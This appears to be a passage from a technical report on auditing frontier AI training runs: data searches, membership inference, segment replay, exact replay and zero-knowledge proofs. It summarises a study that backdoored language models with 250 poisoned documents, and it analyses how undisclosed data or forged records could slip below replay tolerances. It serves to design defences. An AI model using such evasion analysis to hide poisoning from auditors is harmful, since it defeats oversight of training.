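Later work suggests that the traces last longer than one segment. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared an existing Pythia checkpoint from step 140,000 with the order of the data used up to step 70,000. The probability of a match at least that close occurring by chance was below 1 in 10^65. The traces were stronger in a model with 6.9 billion parameters than in three smaller ones, which is encouraging for frontier models, but the example model is about 145 times larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

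*OVIG* (2026) proposes a different way to verify training and uses the memorization test as a baseline, on segments of only 10 steps. It sets the pass mark using a run known to be honest. Auditors of a frontier model have no such run, so they would have to set the pass mark using segments they had already verified by retraining.

### Searching the listed files

If the developer says it didn't use a particular text, the auditor can search the listed files for it. The auditor first has to decide what counts as a match, because web copies of an article often differ in headlines, punctuation or a few sentences.

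The New York Times and other publishers faced this problem in their copyright case against OpenAI. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes their rules. The Times and the Daily News group ask the judge to rule only on articles that share a run of 16 words with the defendants' copy and have at least 80% of their three-word sequences in it. Ziff Davis, another publisher, counts a text as an exact match if the copy contains 95% of its words, and uses a looser test for revised versions. The publishers would leave weaker matches to a jury.

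Strict rules like these prevent false accusations but miss paraphrases. A 500-word article has 498 three-word sequences. If someone replaces every tenth word, about 70% of the sequences survive and no unchanged run is longer than nine words. Neither of the Times's tests would catch the altered copy, although a model could still learn nearly everything in the article from it.

A list of strings can't define a subject like hazardous biology, so the auditor can instead run a small classifier over all the files. A classifier with 100 million parameters could process the example run's 80 trillion tokens for about $23,000. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, biologists would have about 80 million false alarms to sort through. If the files contained 8 million hazardous documents and it missed 5% of them, 400,000 would go unnoticed. The auditor can estimate the miss rate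 by adding known hazardous documents to the files, and can then calculate an upper limit on the amount of hazardous text, but can't show that there is none.

### Looking for traces in the finished model

An auditor without the training files can try membership inference, working out from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a particular document. The simplest version calculates the model's loss on the document and treats a low loss as a sign of training. Better versions compare this loss with that of a model that wasn't trained on the document, because predictable text can have a low loss in both models.

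These methods work poorly on large language models. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that attacks on the Pythia models barely did better than random guessing. The datasets were huge, the models saw most text about once, and the line between seen and unseen text was unclear. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons the line is unclear. An unseen document may share long passages with the training data, and a slightly edited copy of a training document no longer matches the original.

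That paper tries to reduce the noise by adjusting the score for the model's uncertainty. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) proposes a test for auditors who can see only the model's text output, and it also describes membership signals as hard to isolate. The signal is easier to detect in Choi and colleagues' test because it compares checkpoints from just before and just after the model trained on the text, and averages over thousands of documents.

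Even a fairly accurate test can flag more documents wrongly than correctly when few of them were in the training data. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 documents, and the developer trained on 100 of them. A test that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 90 documents correctly and 495 wrongly.

Long passages that the model reproduces verbatim are much better evidence. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and checks whether it produces the exact continuation. If the model does so with probability q on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) applied this to Pythia 2.8B, counting an email as extracted if that chance was at least 10%. With a very large n, over 5% of training emails met this threshold, compared with under 1%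 of unseen ones. The two sets came from different email collections, which may account for some of the difference.

Failure to extract a text is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, since the model didn't reproduce most of its training emails either. The OpenAI case is a larger example. According to OpenAI's brief, as PPC Land reports it, the publishers' experts contend that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works at issue, or 58%. The experts also sent OpenAI's models more than 250 million prompts, which produced partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works at issue. If the 6.3 million figure is right, the prompts revealed at most about 4.5% of the works OpenAI had used. OpenAI's own study generated more than 68,000 outputs for 710 randomly chosen works and found no verbatim copying, though by the publishers' count about 400 of those works would have been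 in the training data.

An auditor also has to know how often a model would appear to have memorized data it wasn't trained on. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested this on image generators, using 61 images that Stable Diffusion v1.5 might have memorized. A carefully matched comparison confirmed 35 of them, while a simpler one that treated the model's outputs as independent gave 49. A fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion had inherited its memorization from the original model, so evidence that a model memorized data doesn't prove that its latest developer used that data.

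### Testing for leaked benchmark questions

If benchmark questions leak into the training data, the model can score well by remembering answers. The auditor can search the data, including the fine-tuning files and reinforcement learning tasks, for the questions, but the search will miss translations and rewordings that still reveal the answers.

The auditor can check more directly by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing scores. Suppose the model answers 85% of 500 old questions correctly and 75% of 500 new ones. The gap of 10 points is about four times its standard error of 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of 3 points would be inconclusive. The new questions might also be harder, so the auditor should give both sets to models that can't have seen the old ones. The proxy models work for this if the auditor has searched their training data and they can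 answer some of the questions.

An auditor with access to token probabilities can also test for a leak using the order of the questions in the published file. The auditor calculates the probability of the whole file in its published order and in 999 random orders. If the model never saw the file, and the questions aren't arranged by topic or difficulty, the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most probable. This test doesn't need comparison questions, but a developer could defeat it by shuffling the questions before training on them.

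With the pretraining checkpoints, the auditor could look for a sudden jump in memorization of the questions. Scoring 1,000 questions of 200 tokens each at all 1,000 checkpoints would cost about $560, plus the cost of scoring comparison text. Choi and colleagues didn't try this. It would probably work only if the questions came close together in training. If the developer scattered them through the run, each would cause a small jump at a different checkpoint.

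### A court-ordered inspection of OpenAI's data

Outsiders have searched OpenAI's training data as part of the New York Times lawsuit against the company. The newspaper sued in December 2023 and two months later requested documents, including a list of every data sample in the training datasets. OpenAI agreed to let the plaintiffs inspect the pretraining data for the models behind ChatGPT, under terms the two sides would negotiate.

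According to the publishers' July 2026 motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI said at a September 2024 hearing that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops OpenAI provided, and the court ordered this arrangement. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) adds that OpenAI supplied two virtual machines for the searches.

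The publishers say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also accuse OpenAI of refusing to install some of their software and shutting down searches in progress. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. By then the lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, according to *OpenAI Accidentally Deletes Data in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit*.

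OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* instead attributes the erasure to a change of setup that the Times had requested. It says the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage, but that no actual data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again. The publishers say they then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

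The publishers' more serious allegation is that OpenAI could search its data all along and had already searched it for their articles. They say they learned this in April 2026, when an OpenAI witness testified for a second time on the court's orders, six weeks after the main period for gathering evidence ended. OpenAI disputes the allegations. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent. The sanctions motion was still pending when both sides asked for summary judgment in September 2026.

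Despite these problems, the publishers assembled detailed evidence that OpenAI had used their work, including the experts' count of 6.3 million articles. The publishers also say in their brief that OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, under a licence for non-commercial language research, education and technology development. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million works. The public filings are heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check either side's analysis. The publishers were still waiting for a ruling in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

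Inspectors also can't search data that has been deleted. Law360 reports that in a related case brought by authors, a judge ordered OpenAI's lawyers to hand over internal messages about deleting datasets of pirated books, which the company had allegedly used for training. If a developer publishes a hash of each training file beforehand, an auditor can tell that a file is missing, but not what it contained.

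An auditor can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on the software before the inspection and keeping search results on storage that the developer can't erase. The auditor should also ask for a written list of the searches the developer has already run. To check that the search tools work, the auditor can plant known documents in a copy of the data. If a search finds all 60 planted documents, the auditor can be about 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of documents like them.

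## Re-running selected segments of the training run

An auditor can re-run segments of training to check whether the developer trained on data it didn't list, which searching the listed files can't reveal. The auditor loads a saved checkpoint, trains from it on the stated data with the stated settings, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's next checkpoint. Undisclosed data, extra steps or a changed setting would all make the weights differ. Re-running every segment would take as much compute as the original run, so the auditor re-runs a random sample.

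Berghoff (2020), who worked at Germany's federal office for information security, proposed an early version of the idea in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*. Developers would seal their training records with hashes so that others could later check parts of them. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) added a tolerance for hardware noise. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, so they only had to deter thieves, who gain nothing if faking the record costs as much as training. Shavit (2023) applied the method to government oversight, where cheating is harder to deter because a developer hiding a forbidden run may be willing to spend more on faking the record than the run itself cost.

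### The protocol

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training data, its order, the code and the settings.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint with the optimizer's state at the end of each segment and publishes its hash.
3. A public source of randomness, such as the next block of a blockchain, then picks the segments to replay.
4. For each of these, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint, the data and the end checkpoint, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.
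5. The auditor re-runs the segment and measures how far its end weights are from the recorded ones.
6. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, the auditor replays the segment again to rule out a fault, then asks the developer to explain.

The developer can use a hash tree to combine many hashes into one. The developer hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one root hash remains. To prove that a checkpoint is one of 1,000 in the tree, the developer reveals that checkpoint and about ten other hashes, which disclose nothing about the other 999.

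The auditor must draw the segments after the developer has made its commitment. As Berghoff warned, a developer who knows in advance which segments will be checked can falsify the others without risk. Each segment of the run must also start exactly where the previous one ended. *OVIG* enforces this with a single ordered list of states, from the declared starting weights to the finished model. Otherwise, an auditor might verify segments of a run that didn't produce the released model.

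### Measuring the match

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use this measure:

error = (distance from re-run end weights to recorded end weights) / (distance from starting weights to re-run end weights)

The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all the weights. Dividing it by the segment's movement makes early and late segments comparable, since the weights barely move near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. If the re-run moves the weights by 50 units and ends 1 unit from the recorded checkpoint, the error is 0.02. If the developer skipped the segment and recorded the starting checkpoint again as the end, the error is exactly 1. Choi and colleagues instead divide by the average of the re-run's movement and the recorded movement, which gives 2 for a skipped segment. An auditor therefore can't apply a tolerance from one paper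 to the other's formula.

A large change to a few weights can have little effect on a single measure of total distance. Suppose rounding in an honest run shifts each of the example model's 1 trillion weights by 1 unit, for a Euclidean distance of 1 million units. Shifting 1,000 of them by another 10,000 units each raises that distance by only about 5%.

*OVIG* checks a re-run segment by comparing gradients. The auditor calculates the gradient at the re-run weights and at the recorded weights, using the same batch of data, and sorts the differences by size. The segment fails if the difference at any of several percentiles, including the maximum, exceeds its limit. The limits are based on the differences found in honest replays on ten types of GPU, multiplied by a safety factor of three.

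The method caught every attack in tests on language, image-classification and image-generation models. In one, an attacker who knew the limits kept its changes within them but couldn't alter the model's behaviour as intended. The older distance check let the same kind of attack through in at least one setting. The tests covered post-training of fairly small models, and the method targets only deviations that show in the gradients.

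### How large a difference to allow

Jia and colleagues measured how far honest replays drift from the original run, as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. For a small image classifier, the error was about 0.001 when they replayed one step at a time. When they replayed all 78,000 steps continuously, it was 0.96, so the re-run ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. For replays of about 390 steps, or one pass through the data, the error stayed well below 0.96.

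The tolerance has to be above the largest error in honest replays and below the distance between unrelated models. Within that range, the auditor should keep it low.

To measure the error in an honest replay, Nguyen and colleagues have the auditor train a separate model, replay segments of that training run, and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error. The extra run would be far too expensive for a frontier model. Choi and colleagues use the distances between several re-runs of the same declared data as a cheaper reference. Three replays of one segment of the example run would cost about $2 million, and the auditor wouldn't have to assume that any of the developer's checkpoints were honest. If the developer and the auditor use different types of chip, the replays should cover both.

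Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that replay errors grow with the number of steps and with the number of layers the auditor re-runs together. The example run's 1,000-step segments would therefore need a looser tolerance than single steps.

### Tying the record to one dataset

Replay shows that the stated data leads from one checkpoint to the next, but the developer might have found a second dataset that does so too. Baker and colleagues call the missing property uniqueness: it must be infeasible to produce a convincing record except by doing the declared training. To achieve it, Choi and colleagues rely on the seed that fixes the starting weights and the data order. They calculate it from the documents like this:

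seed = H( H(d1) | H(d2) | … | H(dn) | r )

H is a public hash function, d1 to dn are the documents, the vertical bar means joining strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The developer can also hold out the last documents in the shuffled order as validation text, which prevents it from picking convenient ones. An auditor needs only the document hashes to recompute the seed.

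To steer the weights with a specially chosen document, the developer must know what the weights will be when the run reaches that document. But adding the document changes the seed, and with it the data order, so the developer's calculation no longer applies. Repeating the calculation for the new order changes the seed again. Choi and colleagues argue that nobody can do better than guess and check. The number r lets an honest developer run several experiments on the same data.

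The argument depends on the assumption that runs starting from different random weights also end with very different weights. This is usually true of large networks, but Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that it must be, and the assumption fails for very simple models. A developer that adds new data part-way through a run can derive a new seed for each addition, as long as each addition is large.

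### Catching undisclosed data

The seed doesn't stop a developer from mixing a second, undisclosed dataset into the run, but replay can catch this. When Choi and colleagues retrained GPT-2 segments that they had secretly added text to, the recorded weights were clearly farther from the re-run than honest re-runs were from each other, even for the 5% addition from GitHub. In a smaller Pythia model, replay also detected an addition of about 3% from the same source as the declared data.

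In one of the example run's segments, 5% is 4 billion tokens. These experiments don't show that replay would reveal 8 million undisclosed tokens, which would be only a ten-thousandth of the segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can miss small additions, including copyrighted works and the documents needed to plant a backdoor. A shorter replay is more sensitive. If all 8 million tokens were in one step, they would be equal to a tenth of its batch, and replaying that step would probably expose them, but the auditor would have to draw that step out of a million.

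The auditor can improve the odds of picking a segment with added data by first measuring how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, which requires no training. In the GPT-2 experiment, the weights moved unusually far during the segments with added data. Choi and colleagues recommend replaying such segments along with a random selection. The random ones are necessary because a developer that added data to every segment would increase all the distances, so no segment would stand out.

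### The SciCheck experiments

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who verify each other's work, and measured how often replay detects cheating. Before training, a scientist posts the full recipe for a run to a tamper-evident ledger, which keeps every attempt, including rejected ones. During training, the scientist commits to the checkpoints at the end of each epoch, a full pass through the data. The scientist then keeps a randomly drawn set of segments and deletes the rest. This cut storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what keeping every checkpoint would take.

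In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues did 1,620 training runs on three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In some runs, the scientist trained the network honestly. In others, the scientist reversed the signs of some gradients, corrupted part of the data, or skipped the last part of training and made up the record. For each run, the auditor replayed 10 segments of 50 steps each.

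SciCheck rejected every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, since these changes affected every segment. It also rejected 4.4% of honest runs of one network, an image classifier, and none of the other two. For the made-up records, the results were close to what chance predicts:

| Share of the run that the scientist skipped | Most that should pass 10 replays | Share that passed, by type of network |
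|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% is for the image classifier, where 22 of 45 dishonest runs passed. In 21 of those, the draw missed the skipped segments. In the other, the draw included a segment in which the scientist had completed 35 of the 50 steps, but the error of 0.58 was within that run's tolerance of 0.65. Tolerances for the classifier ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because its calculations varied so much between repeats, and an auditor with a tolerance of 0.84 could miss serious cheating.

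SciCheck also screens each run's logged statistics, such as the size and consistency of the gradients, for signs of tampering. This screening caught strong gradient tampering but did not reliably catch made-up records that copied genuine statistics. None of the three detectors the researchers tried could distinguish these records from honest runs much better than chance. An auditor who has only the developer's logs should therefore put little weight on how normal they look.

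The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mostly because the auditor trained a reference model. The replays took under 1.5 seconds per run. For a frontier model, an auditor would have to drop the reference run and keep the replays.

### How many segments to draw

If a share f of the segments is false, and a replay always exposes a false one, each draw misses with probability 1 − f. The chance that k draws catch at least one is:

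chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

For the example run, this gives:

| False share of the run | Draws | Chance of detection | Cost of replaying full segments | Cost of replaying single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 65% | $6.7 million | $6,740 |
| 10% | 29 | 95% | $19.5 million | $19,500 |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | $6.7 million | $6,740 |
| 1% | 299 | 95% | $201 million | $201,000 |

The formula slightly overstates how many full segments are needed, because an auditor wouldn't draw the same one twice. If 10 of 1,000 segments are false, re-running 258 different ones gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, but it would still cost $174 million. An auditor can therefore afford to re-run full segments only to catch large-scale cheating. In Berghoff's example of a smaller manipulation, 5 of 2,500 segments are false and the auditor checks 50, which leaves the developer about a 90% chance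 of not being caught.

Re-running a single step costs a thousandth as much as re-running a full segment, and it gives the same chance of detection if the developer falsified whole segments, because every step in a false segment is false. The advantage disappears if the false steps are scattered. Suppose one segment in ten contains a single false step. Re-running 29 full segments would in principle still give a 95% chance of catching the developer, for $19.5 million. The auditor would need almost 30,000 single steps for the same chance, at a cost of about $20 million. Even re-running full segments might not reveal the false steps, because the effect of one false step in 1,000 could be smaller than the tolerance.

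### Drawing single steps during the run

To replay a step, the auditor needs the exact state of training just before it. For the example model, that state takes up about 14 terabytes, with 2 for the weights and 12 for the optimizer's running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. The 1,000 ordinary checkpoints take up 14 petabytes. Saving the state at all 1 million steps would take 14 exabytes, or nearly half a million hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

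So the draw has to take place during the run, while the states still exist. SciCheck's method of committing, drawing and deleting could work here with a much shorter cycle. After each step, the developer would publish a hash of the current state and hold the state for about a minute, until a public random number determined whether to keep it. At 12 seconds a step, the developer would hold about six states at once, or 84 terabytes. If each step had a 0.03% chance of selection, the draw would select about 300 steps over the run. Storing the states before and after each one would take 8.4 petabytes, less than the ordinary checkpoints take.

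Each step should have the same chance of selection regardless of earlier draws. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the number of draws is fixed and the developer can watch them, the developer knows after the last draw that nobody will check the rest of the run. The auditor should also run the replays only after training has finished. Jin and colleagues warn that a developer who sees audits in progress can learn something about how the auditor samples.

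An auditor who arrives after the run can't use this method, because the intermediate states no longer exist. Choi and colleagues suggest a workaround in which the developer re-runs a drawn segment on its own cluster, saving states more often, and the auditor then replays a few of the shorter stretches between them. The developer still pays $674,000 for each segment, but the auditor's share falls to a few thousand dollars.

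*OVIG* reduces storage by keeping only every 2,000th state. For a language model with 4 billion parameters, this cut storage by a factor of 1,996, and the check still caught every attack tested. However, each replay then covers 2,000 steps, which would cost $1.3 million in the example run.

### Forged records

The sampling formula assumes that a false segment always fails when the auditor replays it. But researchers have forged records that passed early versions of the check and took less work to produce than honest training would have.

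Choi and colleagues replied by combining several defences. The seed fixes the starting weights and the data order, the memorization test covers every segment, and the auditor replays segments to settle doubtful cases. They say this combination stops every attack published by 2023 that would work on large models. But they present the protocol as an opening proposal and don't claim to have proved it secure. Shavit adds that the developer must commit to its records before it knows which tests the auditor will use, so auditors can keep some tests secret, as international nuclear inspectors do.

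Nguyen and colleagues didn't test forgeries designed to pass replay, so their detection rates apply only to cruder cheating. An auditor can be fairly confident that replay will catch a developer that cheated crudely, but less confident that it will catch one that planned a deception before the run began.

### Where the auditor would run the replays

The auditor needs at least 175 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the example model's 14-terabyte state. On 1,000 H100s, one step takes about 20 minutes, 299 steps take just over four days, and a full segment takes two weeks.

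Shavit proposes replaying the segments on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, to protect the developer's data, weights and code. The developer loads the files there, software checks them against the published hashes and replays the segments, and only the verdict leaves the cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that partial re-running on such a cluster could verify practically all the properties of a training run, including its architecture, settings and data.

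Jin and colleagues designed a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a closed model. It divides training by layer as well as by step, so each piece is small enough to re-run inside a secure enclave on an ordinary processor. For a model with 14 billion parameters, re-running one piece took between 30 seconds and about two minutes. But keeping the necessary records slowed training by 11% to 28% and took up at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. This overhead may be acceptable for a small fine-tuning job, but not for pretraining on 80 trillion tokens.

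### Claims that replay leaves open

A successful replay shows that the developer used the stated data in that segment. As Berghoff stresses, it doesn't show that the data is harmless, so somebody still has to inspect the data.

Replay also covers only the declared run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) extends the idea to everything a cluster does. A device would hash the cluster's network traffic, and the operator would later have to reproduce the traffic behind hashes the auditor picks. After enough matches, the auditor could conclude that the chips had no time left for undeclared work. The operator would have to choose how much traffic each hash covers. One hash a month would take almost no storage, but checking it would require repeating a month of computing.

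An auditor can replay only part of reinforcement learning, because the developer can't commit to the rollouts in advance. With a complete log, the auditor could re-run the weight updates from the recorded rollouts and confirm that the optimizer used them. To check that the model generated those rollouts, the auditor could calculate how probable each token was under the weights recorded at the time. A rollout that the model would almost never have produced probably came from somewhere else.

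## Exact replay and cryptographic proof of training

Undisclosed data can escape a replay if its effect on the weights is smaller than the tolerance. If honest re-runs reproduced the developer's weights exactly, the auditor could compare two hashes with no tolerance, and any mismatch would mean a fault or a false record. Engineers can now achieve exact replay for small models, but with heavy overhead. Cryptographers are working on a way for the developer to prove that the training took place as stated, without the auditor re-running anything.

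### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. As a result, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

The bracket in the second line should equal −65,503. But FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the result rounds back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

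Chips add many numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently. Badash and colleagues found that when Nvidia's Ampere chips multiply small blocks of numbers, they add eight products to the running total, then the other eight. The newer Hopper chips, which include the H100, add all 16 at once and keep one more bit of precision. The size of the cluster also affects the grouping, because the chips split each batch between them and then add up their gradients.

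Even on a single chip, the order of arithmetic operations can depend on what else is running. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts while varying the other prompts processed alongside them. The models' token probabilities shifted, mostly those between 0.1 and 0.9. They tested finished models, but training relies on the same kinds of operations.

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result each time on the same machine. That doesn't help an auditor who has a different type of chip. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that models trained on three types of Nvidia GPU differed even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings.

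### What a tolerance can hide

If the average document has 1,000 tokens, each 80-million-token batch in the example run holds 80,000 documents, so one extra document would make up about 0.001% of a batch. A single rounding in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, can change a number by up to 0.4%. Unless the document had an unusually strong effect, an auditor couldn't distinguish its contribution from the rounding differences in an honest re-run.

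A small number of such documents can plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made models produce gibberish when they read a trigger phrase. This took 250 poisoned documents, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack didn't work with 100 documents.

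The example model is 77 times larger than the largest one tested, and a subtler backdoor might need more than 250 documents. But if 250 were still enough, they would make up about one token in 320 million.

Exact replay can detect a single extra document, but only in a step that the auditor replays. If the developer put the 250 documents in 250 different steps, replaying 299 random steps would have a 7% chance of catching one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to replay about 12,000 steps, which is possible but would cost $8.1 million at ordinary speed. Storing the starting states would take 168 petabytes, 12 times as much as the ordinary checkpoints. If the comparison allowed a tolerance wide enough to hide one document, even replaying every step wouldn't detect the documents.

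### Three ways to make replay exact

In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the developer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each main operation. Differences between chips start in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. But occasionally the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the rounding were to whole numbers, for example, the developer's 2.4999 would become 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 would become 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

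With this method, Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced the training of a 23-million-parameter image classifier and a 117-million-parameter language model across all three GPU types. But the developer has to store a large log of rounding decisions, and training is slower because an H100's peak speed with 64-bit numbers is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed.

Hawkeye doesn't require the developer to change anything, and the auditor only needs to know which GPU the developer used. Badash and colleagues fed Nvidia chips carefully chosen numbers to work out their order of addition, internal precision and rounding rule. They then wrote a program that imitates the chips on an ordinary processor. It matched the real chips bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices.

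The simulation is very slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple processor. At that speed, one step of the example run would take about 5,000 years. Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues haven't yet applied it to a whole model. For now, an auditor could use it to spot-check individual multiplications.

The third method is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes RepOps, a software library that does this. In the paper's tests, RepOps slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, and training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took about 60% longer.

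Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. In Verde, if the developer and the auditor get different hashes for the same segment, they compare hashes of intermediate states to find the first step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step. A referee reruns just that operation to see who was wrong, which takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. A regulator could act as the referee with modest hardware. The procedure also protects an honest developer from an auditor with a faulty chip, but it can't produce the right answer if both sides are dishonest.

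### Open-1B, a run that anyone can replay

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released a language model trained entirely with RepOps. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first fully auditable open-source language model. It has 1.61 billion parameters, and Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s for about a month. At $2 an hour per GPU, that would cost about $68,000. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps.

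Anyone can replay a step on a single computer, including an ordinary PC, a Mac or a machine with a consumer Nvidia card. This required more than a fixed order of addition inside each chip:

- The order of the data depends only on the dataset and the random seed, so it stays the same with any number of chips.
- The software calculates each random number from the seed and a position, because different chips' built-in generators produce different numbers from the same seed.
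- The 48 chips add their gradients in a fixed order. The auditor's computer does each chip's work in turn and adds the results in that order.
- All the chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's chips do so by default.

The run stopped and restarted several times. Each restart repeated some steps, so Gensyn could check the new hashes against the old ones.

Auditing the whole run still takes a lot of computing. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 H100s, which is equivalent to about 22 minutes on one. The full run would take a single H100 more than three and a half years. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. The saved states are 100 steps apart, so to check a step between two of them, a volunteer first has to replay the steps from the earlier one.

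Donaghy and colleagues put the overall slowdown at about five times. They compared training speeds with those of standard, heavily optimized software running the same model, which gives these ratios:

| Version of the fixed-order software | Slowdown on 8 H100s | Slowdown on 48 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | 6.8 times | 5.2 times |
| 8-bit numbers, with a hash at every step | 7.2 times | 6.7 times |
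| 16-bit numbers | 12.2 times | 8.8 times |

The figure of five excludes hashing, which Gensyn did throughout the real run and expects to make much faster. The slow network between the machines also makes the figure look better, because it slowed the standard software more than Gensyn's. Frontier clusters have faster networks, so the figures for 8 chips may be a better guide. All these figures are far above Verde's 60%, probably because Verde's test used an older chip and a less optimized baseline.

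At five times the usual compute, the example run would take 1.7 billion H100-hours and cost $3.4 billion. On 100,000 H100s, it would last 700 days instead of 140. For the extra $2.7 billion, an auditor could repeat the ordinary run four times. Replaying a segment would also cost five times as much, or $3.4 million.

The model's quality also suffered. Gensyn used 8-bit numbers for most of the calculations because fixed-order training was even slower with 16-bit numbers. The final loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of a 16-bit model trained on the same data with standard software. The 8-bit numbers are the likely cause, so a developer could probably avoid most of this increase by using 16-bit numbers and accepting a greater slowdown. An increase of 0.2 nats would be very large at the frontier. Training the example model with a hundredth of the compute would raise its loss by less than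 0.1 nats, according to the scaling formulas.

These measurements come from the company that builds the technology. Arun and colleagues also work mainly at Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in demand for verifiable training. RepOps is proprietary, so an independent auditor would want to inspect it or write a compatible version. If the developer and the auditor both used a library with the same flaw, their results could match exactly and still be wrong.

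Volunteers with home computers couldn't audit a frontier run this way. One step of the example run takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a typical Open-1B step, and the run's 14-terabyte state wouldn't fit in a home computer's memory.

### A cheaper option with matching chips

If the auditor uses the same type of chip as the developer, exact replay may cost much less. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), report that the settings needed to make training repeatable slowed a 7-billion-parameter model's training on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. That slowdown would add $11 million to $55 million to the cost of the example run.

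But exact replay hasn't been shown for a model as large as the example, which would probably have to split each layer between several chips. Those chips constantly add up partial results, and with the settings Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend, sums of more than 128 megabytes aren't repeatable. Other settings make them repeatable but cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software for these sums. The auditor would also need access to enough of the same chips, possibly years after the run.

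### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor verify that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer commits to those numbers, then answers random challenges from the auditor. If the calculation is wrong, the developer has only a negligible chance of answering them correctly.

Checking a matrix multiplication shows why random challenges work. Suppose the developer claims that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. The auditor picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, and the check takes far less work than multiplying A by B. Zero-knowledge systems use related checks on numbers that stay hidden. For functions that don't reduce to addition and multiplication, they use tables of permitted input-output pairs.

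A proof of training shows that a stated training procedure, applied to the committed data and starting weights, produces the committed final weights. A proof of evaluation is much easier to make, but shows only how a finished model performs. These are some of the published results:

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step of an image classifier | 10 million | 882 seconds, plus 218 to commit | 0.13 seconds |
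| zkLoRA (2025) | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion | 249 seconds, plus 554 to commit | 3.7 seconds |
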